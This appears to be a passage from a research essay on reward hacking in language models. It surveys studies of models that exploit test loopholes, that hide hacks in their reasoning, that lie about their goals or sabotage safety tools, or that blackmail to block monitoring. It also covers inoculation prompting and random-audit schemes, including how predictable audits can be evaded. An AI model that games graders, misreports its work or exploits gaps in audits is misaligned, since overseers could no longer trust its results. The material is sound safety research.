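Reading documents about the supposed errors barely changed the model's behavior. Once it had practiced exploiting some of the errors, it also exploited the held-out ones, and by the end it did so at a higher rate. It began to mention 911 in answers about contract law, which a set of 47 separate habits would not explain. Two other choices of held-out errors gave similar results. A model that went through the same training without first reading the documents exploited the held-out errors much less often, so knowing about the supposed errors was important to the generalization.

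Marks and colleagues also tested reward model errors that appeared in neither the documents nor the training. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favored code blocks even where these served no purpose. Then they asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer contained a code block. As a control, they used articles that attributed such preferences to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before the exploit training, the model responded to both kinds of article in almost the same way. Afterward, it followed the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of the other groups.

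### How much it matters that the model was told

The documents gave the model much of the information a grader-tracking policy would otherwise have to infer. They listed the errors, explained how reward models are used in training, and discussed language models that had learned to exploit them. The model may therefore have learned partly to act like the AI systems in the documents. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving AI behavior out of their documents.

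The training examples also favored a general rule. To create them, Marks and colleagues told the model to maximize its reward-model score and let it plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plan and trained on the answers. The examples therefore came from a model that was already following its graders' supposed preferences on request. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model has to find a successful exploit before training can reinforce it, and that exploit may be only a narrow trick.

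The experiment therefore shows that training on some known errors can make a model exploit other errors it knows about. It doesn't show that a model would discover those errors, or how often training would produce the same result without the documents. But real models do learn something about reward models from their training text, and Marks and colleagues chose this setup because they thought such knowledge might lead a model to aim at the reward itself.

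A later replication gives mixed support. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same documents with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out errors. Training only on high-scoring answers increased exploitation of the trained errors but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones.

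The replicators suspect that their filter caused the decrease. The filter may have missed examples in which the model could have exploited a held-out error but didn't, and those examples would have taught it to refrain. Preference training would be less affected, because usually neither answer in a pair exploited the held-out error. If this explanation is right, the contrast provides little evidence about whether some training methods are more likely to produce general exploitation.

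New errors described in news articles had only a small effect on the Llama model, and the uncertainty ranges for reward models and other groups largely overlapped. In the original Haiku model, the gap between these groups had grown by 11 percentage points during training. The replication is therefore stronger evidence for generalization to errors a model has already studied than to errors it has just learned about.

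In the trained Llama model, Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, that was active during many exploits. It appeared when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote, and when it read the documents about reward-model errors. The exploits could therefore share a mechanism. But in the original model the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its activity alone doesn't show that a model is seeking reward.

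### Learning to predict the grader before exploiting it

In the Anthropic experiment, the model learned about the grader from documents. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how a model learns this during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on about 3,200 programming problems and scored its programs with an incomplete set of tests that had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counted as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. They used a complete set of tests to identify hacks.

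The researchers use the term proxy reward internalization for a model's combined ability to assess whether a solution is correct, predict whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explain how a wrong solution could pass. They showed each checkpoint the same set of hacks and tested each of the three abilities separately. Two AI judges graded the answers. The internalization score is the share of hacks for which the model clearly showed all three abilities.

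The model passed the researchers' threshold for assessing correctness at about step 27 of training, for predicting the tests at step 47 and for reasoning about exploits at step 103. It did not begin hacking frequently until about step 164. In its reasoning at step 40, the model defended 82 percent of its hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it defended 14 percent and acknowledged that 74 percent were wrong.

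The score also predicted future hacking. After 20 more steps, checkpoints that had high scores but hacked less than 5 percent of the time reached an average hacking rate of 37 percent. Checkpoints that had low scores but already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time reached only 25 percent. Developers who watch only for successful hacks could therefore miss a model that is about to start hacking.

To see how the model responded to a different grader, Beigi and colleagues made three copies of it at about step 180 of training and closed two of the three loopholes for each copy. The copies were not told of the change, but each moved to the loophole that remained, and 60 steps later their hacking rates were between 49 and 61 percent. Their ability to explain the remaining exploit increased 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did.

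This flexibility is not strong evidence of generalization, because the original training had included all three loopholes and the copies did not have to find an unfamiliar kind of flaw. A model that had learned three separate exploits could respond in the same way, as training strengthened the one that still worked. The early rise in the model's ability to explain the exploit suggests that it had learned more than separate exploits, but a better test would use a loophole it had never encountered.

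### Knowing how to exploit a grader and doing it

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with models of different sizes. The smallest acquired little ability to model the tests and seldom hacked.

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Internalization score | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.78 | 65% |

The jump between the two smallest models looks like a threshold, which fits the expectation that a model must be capable enough to represent its grader before it can track the grader. But larger models are also better at programming and at answering questions about code, so comparing model sizes alone doesn't show that modeling the grader caused the hacking.

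Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, scored 0.82, higher than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but hacked only 48 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that its earlier safety training prevented some of the hacking without reducing its understanding of the tests. The score therefore measures an ability that a model may or may not use. An honest programmer, for example, can explain how a bad program would pass a weak test. The questions also mentioned a "limited proxy evaluator", which may have prompted models to think about a weakness they would otherwise have ignored.

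An intervention on the model's internal activity gives some evidence that the ability contributes to hacking. When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with all three abilities, the hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without the flawed tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Ordinary failures also became more common, so the intervention did not simply turn hacks into honest solutions.

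Accurate grading nearly stopped the hacking but left the ability in place. In another copy of the model from step 180, the researchers replaced the flawed tests with the complete set of tests. The hacking rate dropped from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the internalization score stayed at about 0.73. Random rewards, by contrast, reduced that score to about 0.15. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps of accurate grading, the model returned to frequent hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This quick return alone does not show that the model has a general motivation to satisfy graders, because a stored habit could also come back quickly.

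In these experiments, the grader changed after the model had learned to hack, so they can't show which kinds of grader error produce grader-tracking. A more direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks from the start, giving some copies accurate graders, some graders with a single shared flaw, and some graders with many different flaws that the copies could detect. Researchers could then implant opposing beliefs in each copy and compare how closely each copy's behavior followed the grader.

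## How the same exploit can teach different lessons

Such an experiment would vary the graders. Other researchers have instead kept the grader and the exploit fixed and varied what they told the model about the exploit. The resulting models cheated in similar ways during training but behaved differently elsewhere, so the reward gap alone can't determine what a model learns.

In the date-counting task, suppose training has taught the agent to return 365 for the leap-year span because a wrong test expects it. The agent earns the same extra point whichever of three lessons it learned. It might have learned to satisfy the grader, as a grader-tracking policy does. It might have learned that it is the kind of system that cheats, which could affect its conduct where nobody is grading. Or, if the developers had told it that they were looking for bad tests and wanted every test passed by any means,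 it might have learned only that exploiting bad tests is allowed here.

### Cheating that spread beyond the tests

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws also gave harmful and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to reward-hack can have the same effect.

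MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its commercial models. These environments had the same three loopholes as Beigi and colleagues' programming problems, including exiting before a test can fail. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find hacks unaided. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore gave the model knowledge of the hacks, either through hints in the prompt or through synthetic documents that it read before reinforcement learning.

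The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model then began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers, then prepared a harmless-sounding lie. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. They had never trained or instructed it to deceive anyone. None of this helped it pass a coding test, so a change in the model's general character explains the behavior better than an aim of satisfying the grader.

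Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewarded good behavior in chat-like conversations. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out a job. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misalignment.

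The gap probably reflects what the safety training covered. Anthropic later disclosed that nearly all of its harmlessness training at the time of Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. Adding tool definitions to this training and varying the system prompts substantially reduced agentic misalignment, even though the tools were useless for the requests. More diverse safety training also worked in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study.

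### Permitting the exploit during training

Another remedy in that study was inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had introduced it a month earlier in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers add a line to the training prompt that permits or requests the unwanted behavior, and leave it out when they deploy the model. The grader still rewards the exploit and the model still learns it, but using it no longer breaks an instruction.

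In a simple example, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they told the model in the training prompt that it always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered in English without that prompt, though often still in capitals. It had learned to use capitals as a general habit but had linked Spanish to the prompt.

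In Anthropic's coding environments, giving models permission to hack reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, while strictly warning them against hacking increased it. A model that hacks after a warning is rewarded for disobeying its developers, so training also strengthens disobedience. The Decoder reports that Anthropic now gives this permission when training Claude, as a backup safeguard against undetected hacks.

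Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about exiting early and hard-coding answers. They then measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two staged temptations, in which the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it, or frame a colleague for a compliance violation to expand its own role. Models that had learned to hack without permission became clearly more misaligned, while those that had hacked with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The task, the exploits and the grader were the same, so the reward gap can't account for the difference.

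The wording of the permission matters a lot. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026), Jose fine-tuned models on subtler hacks, in which plausible code silently returns hard-coded expected answers when it fails. The table compares those results with others.

| What the training prompt told the model | Kind of training | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking is acceptable (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | 75 to 90 percent lower |
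| Do not hack (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | Higher |
| It is a malicious, evil assistant (Tan and colleagues) | Imitation of insecure code | Much lower |
| Users often ask it for code (Tan and colleagues) | Imitation of insecure code | Not reduced |
| Please hack, this is desirable here (*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*) | Imitation of subtle hacks | Little change |
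| A long description of the hacks, with an example (*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*) | Imitation of subtle hacks | Eliminated |

Jose suggests that a short permission fails on subtle hacks because the model can't tell which behavior it covers. This limits the method, since developers can describe in detail only the hacks they already know about. A reader of the post suggested that the long prompt may instead have reduced misalignment by reducing learning in general.

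Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the bad behavior before training. In four of their five tests, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with how much protection it later gave, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But small changes in wording could still make a prompt less effective. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

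### Why permission might change the lesson

MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the text a model is pretrained on links cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. On this account, learning to cheat makes the other kinds more likely too, unless permission to cheat breaks the link.

Jose and Stastny tested whether they could break the link between reward hacking and misalignment in advance. They trained the Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking, even in debate, and approved more of its own hacks. Yet after reinforcement learning without a prompt permitting hacks, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models not trained on the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the existing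 association instead of replacing it.

A second set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't already make. Learning to hack then did make the model's ethical answers more consequentialist. Associations can therefore shape what a model learns from an exploit, and documents on this scale can apparently add a new association more easily than they can override an existing one. The result comes from one model and one environment, and the documents contained far less text than the original training data. The result also shows that asking a model whether it thinks hacking is acceptable is a poor way to predict which lesson it will learn.

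Tan and colleagues put more emphasis on how surprising a training example is to the model. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, the loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If a bad answer has a probability of 1 percent under an ordinary prompt, the loss is 4.6. If an inoculation prompt raises the probability to 80 percent, the loss is 0.22, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. Part of their evidence is that a prompt relying on an invented fact protected the model only after they had taught it the fact.

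A less favorable explanation is that the model merely ties the behavior to the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, argue that any difference between training and test prompts can make a learned trait seem weaker. When they rephrased the inoculation prompts during training, so that the model couldn't tie the behavior to one wording, more of the unwanted behavior returned. But this can't fully explain the effect if irrelevant prompts protect less than relevant ones. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.3 percent or less, a larger reduction than placebo prompts achieved. Part of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present.

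### Open models that hack without turning malicious

The UK AI Security Institute tried to repeat Anthropic's experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports training two Olmo 3 models and two gpt-oss models on competition programming problems with the same three loopholes. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. When the models had only read about the hacks in synthetic documents, the Olmo models learned to use them and the gpt-oss models did not.

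Broader misalignment was much less consistent. One Olmo model framed its colleague in 65 percent of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of Betley and colleagues' standard questions. Other hacking models showed little change on most tests. Some Olmo and gpt-oss models became more misaligned after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of hacking, the researchers therefore needed comparison models trained without loopholes.

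Inoculation did not clearly help. The researchers trained the smaller Olmo model with six prompt wordings, ranging from requesting hacks to forbidding them. The model learned to hack with all six, and its rates of blackmail and framing were highest with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because each wording had only one run and training penalized drift from the starting model, which may have reduced misalignment. Jose and Stastny adapted the same two temptations, ran each condition several times, and found that inoculation clearly helped.

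Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate hacking with immorality less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of themselves as the ones doing it. They also point out that three loopholes are easy to memorize, and expect more varied ones to produce more misalignment.

Yudelson and Ivanov found the opposite when they trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wider variety of hackable coding tasks without telling them that hacks existed. Gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. In one environment, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also hacked more in unfamiliar environments. But they scored about zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six misalignment tests, apart from a fault that Kimi had shown before training.

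These models can become broadly misaligned, since fine-tuning them on examples of bad behavior made them so. Yudelson and Ivanov think the lack of synthetic documents may matter, because such documents could teach a model to see separate tricks as a single trait called reward hacking. But Anthropic's model also became misaligned when it got its knowledge only from prompts.

Forbidding the exploit didn't make these models malicious either. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a warning that hacking was among the clearest signs of a "broken, misaligned model". Hacking dropped briefly, then recovered, and the misalignment scores stayed near zero. The models had already learned to hack before the warning, so the test doesn't show what they would have learned if it had been there from the start.

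Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, varied the instructions from the start, using four open models and five framings that ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised the hacks. One model could still identify the three tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking. A model can thus break a rule for reward without coming to describe itself as a cheat.

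### Misbehavior behind a cue

Low misalignment scores on standard tests may only mean that the tests lack the cue that triggers misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but gave them 4.3 percent of the time when the question added "in the maritime industry". In other experiments, they trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behavior. These models also passed the standard questions, but asking them to format the answer as a Python string raised the misalignment rate about tenfold, to 0.41 percent.

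Inoculation prompts can also become cues for the behavior they are meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers matching Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later prompts omitted the instruction, most of the resulting models almost never identified themselves as Hitler, compared with 31 percent of the time after training without inoculation. When prompts included it, they did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The wording a prompt shares with the inoculation prompt only partly predicts whether it will work as a cue. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, a prompt is more likely to bring back the suppressed behavior if it puts the model in an internal state like the one the inoculation prompt produced.

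A cue brings back more than the trained behavior. The model trained on fish recipes gave bad advice about money, though it had never been trained to. If a model had learned only that a behavior is allowed in a certain setting, it should resume that behavior there and do nothing worse. These models seem to have learned a generally bad character that appears only in certain settings.

This evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, and conditions closer to Anthropic's weakened the effect. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own false trivia answers, as a model does in reinforcement learning, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when it learned from another model's. Prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt had no effect. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples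 also reduced the rate. Dubiński and colleagues add that reward hacking is less inherently harmful than writing insecure code or playing Hitler, so it may be less strongly linked to a malicious character. None of these experiments checked for cues after full reinforcement learning with inoculation, so Anthropic's 75 to 90 percent may overstate how much misalignment the method removes.

### Telling the lessons apart

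Scores on the training task can't separate the three lessons, but changing the situation can.

| Change | "Satisfy the grader" | "I am the kind of system that cheats" | "This is allowed here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe that the grader wants something else | Behavior follows the new preference | Little change | Little change |
| It can do harm that no grader would reward | No added reason to do it | More likely to do it | No more likely to do it |
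| The loophole remains but the permission is gone | Exploits it if that pays | Exploits it | Leaves it alone |

In the first test, Højmark and colleagues implanted beliefs about the grader's preferences, and their reward-hacking versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 followed those supposed preferences more than the originals did. Yudelson and Ivanov's versions of the same two models showed almost no broader misbehavior. Together, the results suggest that a model can become more responsive to graders without taking on a bad character. OpenAI described a similar case, quoted in the discussion of *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Its model took misaligned actions, but its reasoning showed no sign of the malicious persona seen in emergent misalignment.

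Local exploits could still explain much of what Yudelson and Ivanov saw. In new environments, their models often tried the first exploit they came up with and stopped, even when a little searching would have turned up a way to score high. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a broad set of tricks and a slight drive to use them. A strong general motivation to satisfy graders should have produced more even gains wherever scores could be manipulated.

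The second test has a weakness, because a model may behave well if its input suggests it is being evaluated. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned Olmo model it was being evaluated reduced its misbehavior more than telling it to act ethically. The samples were small, but the result suggests that a model that tracks its graders could look harmless in a test and act differently elsewhere.

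### Whether permission makes exploitation a habit

A drawback of inoculation is that the model practices the exploit. In Golechha and colleagues' six runs, the model learned to hack soonest when the prompt asked it to. A behavior repeated thousands of times might persist after the prompt no longer permits it. Developers could then prevent emergent misalignment and still have a model that cheats on its tests.

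Tan and colleagues' results show that the two effects can occur separately. Their "malicious, evil assistant" prompt prevented broad misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code or hacked when the prompt was removed. The prompt had accounted for the bad character but not the specific act. Wichers and colleagues used prompts that requested the act itself. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on solutions that hard-coded the test answers, with an instruction to write code that worked only on the provided test. When the instruction was removed, the model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions with a neutral prompt.

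That model was copying hacks from a data set. In reinforcement learning, a model discovers the hack and then repeats it, and the results are less favorable.

| Study | Hacking without inoculation | Hacking after inoculation, with the permission removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Countdown-Code* | Not compared here | Almost none, after nearly 100% during training |
| *Steering RL Training* | 79% | Low in some runs, almost complete in others |
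| *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) | 49.8% under the training prompt | 23% to 45%, depending on the system prompt |

*Countdown-Code* is the best evidence against the reply that hacking becomes a habit, since two Qwen models nearly stopped hacking when the researchers removed one line from the prompt. But removing that line took away a hint about the loophole as well as permission to use it.

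*Steering RL Training* avoids some of this difficulty. It gave a small Qwen model programming problems in which the model could overwrite the function that checked its answers, and in the baseline runs the model discovered this without a hint. Of the several inoculation prompts tested, the one that protected best stated the loophole outright and told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests, but this prompt also caused the largest loss of programming ability. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* likewise found large differences between runs. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues that also found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

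So the habit reply is right about some models and some prompts, which means a developer can't treat permission as a substitute for fixing the grader. The result on misalignment still matters, because a model that keeps using an exploit is a smaller problem than one that sabotages safety research.

Some newer methods try to keep the benefit while giving the model less practice at cheating. Dubiński and colleagues describe a method from Azarbal and colleagues that collects a model's answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trains on them as though the prompts had permitted it. The model is less likely to produce hacks in the first place, and it learns to resist them even when they are allowed. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds a small number of clean examples under other prompts, which teach the model to keep the wanted behavior without the unwanted one. This substantially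 reduced the unwanted behavior in supervised fine-tuning, but it requires developers to know which examples are clean.

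## Random high-quality audits of training episodes

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes two ways to help the intended motivation survive training. Developers can change the instructions to match what training rewards, as inoculation prompting does, or change what training rewards. Changing the rewards requires better grading, but grading every episode carefully would usually cost too much.

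Random audits are a compromise in which developers grade every episode quickly, regrade a small random share carefully, and use the careful grade to set the reward for those episodes. In the date-counting task, the quick grade comes from the ten tests and the credulous judge. For an audit, an experienced programmer might spend an hour checking the tests against a calendar, reading the code and comparing the summary with what the agent did. A policy that can't tell which episodes the programmer will check has an incentive to do good work in all of them.

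### Where the idea comes from

In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analyzed an arms control game in which an inspector can make only a few inspections over many periods and the other side chooses when to break the treaty. A fixed schedule fails because the violator waits for a gap, so the inspector has to choose at random. In simple games of this kind, some cheating persists because an inspector who expected none would stop paying for inspections. An inspector can avoid this problem by committing to a rate in advance, which a developer can do by writing the audit rate into the training code.

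The economist Gary Becker's analysis in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) favors rare inspections and heavy fines, because inspections are expensive and larger fines cost little. To an offender who cares only about the average penalty, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is as bad as a guaranteed $100 fine.

In Robert Townsend's 1979 work on costly state verification, a lender who can't see a borrower's profits needs to check them only when the borrower claims to have too little to repay, because borrowers gain nothing by overstating their profits. Developers could similarly audit only the attempts that the cheap grader accepts. If it accepts 30 percent of attempts and they audit a fifth of those, they regrade 6 percent of all episodes. But they will miss good work that the cheap grader wrongly rejects.

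Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied rare, careful oversight to AI in early posts on the website Arbital. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an AI system that is about to act consults a human with a small probability, perhaps 0.001 percent. Otherwise, it predicts what the human would have said and uses that prediction. Because consultations are so rare, the human can spend hours on a decision that the machine makes in seconds, and one person can oversee many machines. Christiano would keep the probability above zero because overseers need practice and the system needs real judgments to learn from. At his suggested rate, a training run of 5.3 million attempts, like that of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, would include about 53 consultations.

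Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* is closer to the audit proposal. People label a random subset of the system's decisions after it has made them, and the system learns from those labels. If it can't predict which decisions they will label, the labeled cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behavior on the labeled cases implies good behavior on the others. Dai's (2019) *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* later described a proposal for safe question-answering systems in similar terms.

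Training with little human feedback has worked in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on about 0.1 percent of their interactions. However, their rewards came from a model trained on that feedback, which is also a grader with flaws that agents can exploit. In the audit proposal, the careful grade sets the reward directly.

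### The deterrence condition

Let h be the average score of honest work, x the score of an exploit that goes undetected, and c its score when an audit detects it. Developers audit a share q of episodes, and an audit detects the exploit with probability d. The exploit then earns on average

(1 − qd)x + qdc = x − qd(x − c)

Honest work earns more than this when

qd > (x − h)/(x − c)

The table applies the condition to an exploit that scores 1 when undetected, with audits that detect it half the time.

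| Honest score h | Score when caught c | qd must exceed | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.7 | −2 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | No rate is enough |
| 0.1 | −2 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.1 | −8 | 0.10 | 20% |

In the third row, the exploit averages 0.5, five times as much as honest work, even when developers audit every episode. Audits are therefore weakest on hard tasks, where exploits are already most attractive.

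Audits are weaker still against a policy that works honestly first and exploits only after it knows it has failed. For that policy, h is the score of a failed attempt, which is close to zero. If an audit only takes back the reward, so that c is also zero, the policy loses almost nothing by trying the exploit. To deter the exploit, developers have to score a detected exploit below an honest failure.

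Heavier penalties make false accusations more costly. If audits wrongly flag honest work at a rate w, and flagged work scores c, the condition becomes

q[d(x − c) − w(h − c)] > x − h

With h at 0.7 and c at −2, a false-accusation rate of 10 percent raises the required audit rate from 20 to 24 percent. If audits flag honest work as often as they flag exploits, no penalty helps. Penalties for honest mistakes could also teach a model to avoid difficult tasks or to make its work hard to judge.

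Audits also deter local exploits and grader-tracking policies differently. A local exploit weakens only after audits have penalized it, which happens about once in every 40 uses if q is 5 percent and d is 0.5. A grader-tracking policy that reads or infers that audits exist can stop exploiting before an audit catches it.

### A reward that is right on average

Developers don't have to guess the size of the penalty. Let g be the cheap score and v the careful score. The corrected reward is

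g if there is no audit

g + (v − g)/q if there is an audit

An audit happens with probability q, so the average correction is q × (v − g)/q = v − g. Adding this to g gives an average reward of v, the careful score, even though developers compute it for only a few episodes.

Suppose the routine grader gives an exploit a score of 1, the careful grader gives it 0, and developers audit 5 percent of episodes. An unaudited exploit earns 1, while an audited one earns 1 − 20 = −19. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0. The formula thus imposes the heavy penalty that Becker's analysis favors, but only when the two graders disagree. It also corrects false negatives, because an audit gives a correct solution a reward of 20 if the routine grader rejected it.

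These large corrections add noise, with a variance of

[(1 − q)/q] × (v − g)²

When q = 0.05 and the graders differ by one point, the variance is 19 and the standard deviation is about 4.4, compared with at most 0.5 for a pass-or-fail score. Estimating the exploit's average reward to within a standard error of 0.1 would take about 1,900 uses of it, of which developers would audit about 95. If the graders disagree by one point in only 2 percent of attempts, the added variance across all attempts is 0.38. It rises to 9.5 if an exploit spreads to half of the attempts.

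Like randomly flipped verdicts, this noise slows learning but doesn't change which behavior earns the most reward on average. Auditing more often reduces the noise but takes more grading time. Auditing 5 percent of 5.3 million attempts requires 265,000 careful grades. At ten minutes each, that is about 44,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person.

The audits also give developers evidence about the routine grader that its own records can't provide. A random sample of the policy's current outputs can include exploits nobody thought to look for. Developers could then fix a flaw in the grader instead of waiting for penalties to stop the policy from exploiting it.

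The corrected reward is only as accurate as the careful grader. If that grader also accepts the exploit half the time, the exploit earns an average reward of 0.5, still more than honest work that averages 0.1.

### How training can undo the correction

A correction that is right on average may no longer be right after the training code processes it. Suppose the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. The exploit then gets −1 instead of −19 when audited, and its average reward rises from 0 to 0.9.

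DeepSeek's advantage formula causes a similar problem. If an exploit passes while the 15 honest attempts in its group fail, its advantage is +3.87 without an audit. An audit lowers its score to −19, but this also increases the group's standard deviation, which the formula divides by. The advantage is then −3.87, and would be the same if the score were −1 or −1,000.

| How training treats the exploit | Not audited (95%) | Audited (5%) | Average |
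|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward | +1 | −19 | 0 |
| Reward clipped at −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.9 |
| Advantage within the group | +3.87 | −3.87 | +3.49 |

Under this formula, training still strongly favors the exploit even though its average corrected reward is no higher than that of an honest failure. To prevent this in the example, developers would have to audit at least half the attempts.

Subtracting the group's mean does no harm, because it preserves differences in average reward. Developers could therefore skip the division, or divide by the standard deviation of the ordinary grader's scores, which doesn't depend on the audit. The audited exploit would then have an advantage of about −74, which on average exactly offsets the smaller, more frequent gains.

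An update that large can run into other limits. Training code often caps the total size of an update, and GRPO limits how far one batch can change the probability of an attempt. Adam, a common optimizer, also divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) had to modify Adam in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* because this division would have canceled part of the weighting they wanted to apply.

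Developers could avoid these problems by auditing every attempt in randomly chosen groups and training only on those groups. No attempt would then need a correction 20 times the size of the grading error. But at a 5 percent audit rate, developers would discard 95 percent of their episodes.

### What audits can miss

Christiano's guarantee requires that the system can't predict its audits. Suppose long tasks take hours to check, so developers audit 40 percent of short tasks and no long ones. If half of the tasks are short, the overall audit rate is 20 percent, which would deter the exploit in the second row of the deterrence table if the audits were spread evenly. But a policy that does honest work on short tasks and exploits the grader on long ones averages 0.85, compared with 0.7 for honest work on both. Developers therefore need some chance of an audit in every kind of episode, and should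 choose which episodes to audit only after the model has finished them. The guarantee covers work after deployment only if the random audits continue.

Unpredictable audits can still fail if the careful grader shares the cheap grader's flaws. Leading AI judges make many of the same errors, so a second, stronger judge may accept many of the exploits that got past the first. If a shared flaw lowers d from 0.5 to 0.1, the required audit rate in the same row rises from 20 to 100 percent. A good audit needs a different source of evidence, such as running the code on new cases, or a better method of judging, such as debate between AI systems.

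Detection rates also differ between exploits. The condition has to hold for every exploit the policy can find, so developers need enough audits to deter the one that is hardest to detect. If audits never detect a particular exploit, d is zero and neither more audits nor larger penalties will deter it. Penalizing the other exploits may even encourage it by making it the best one left.

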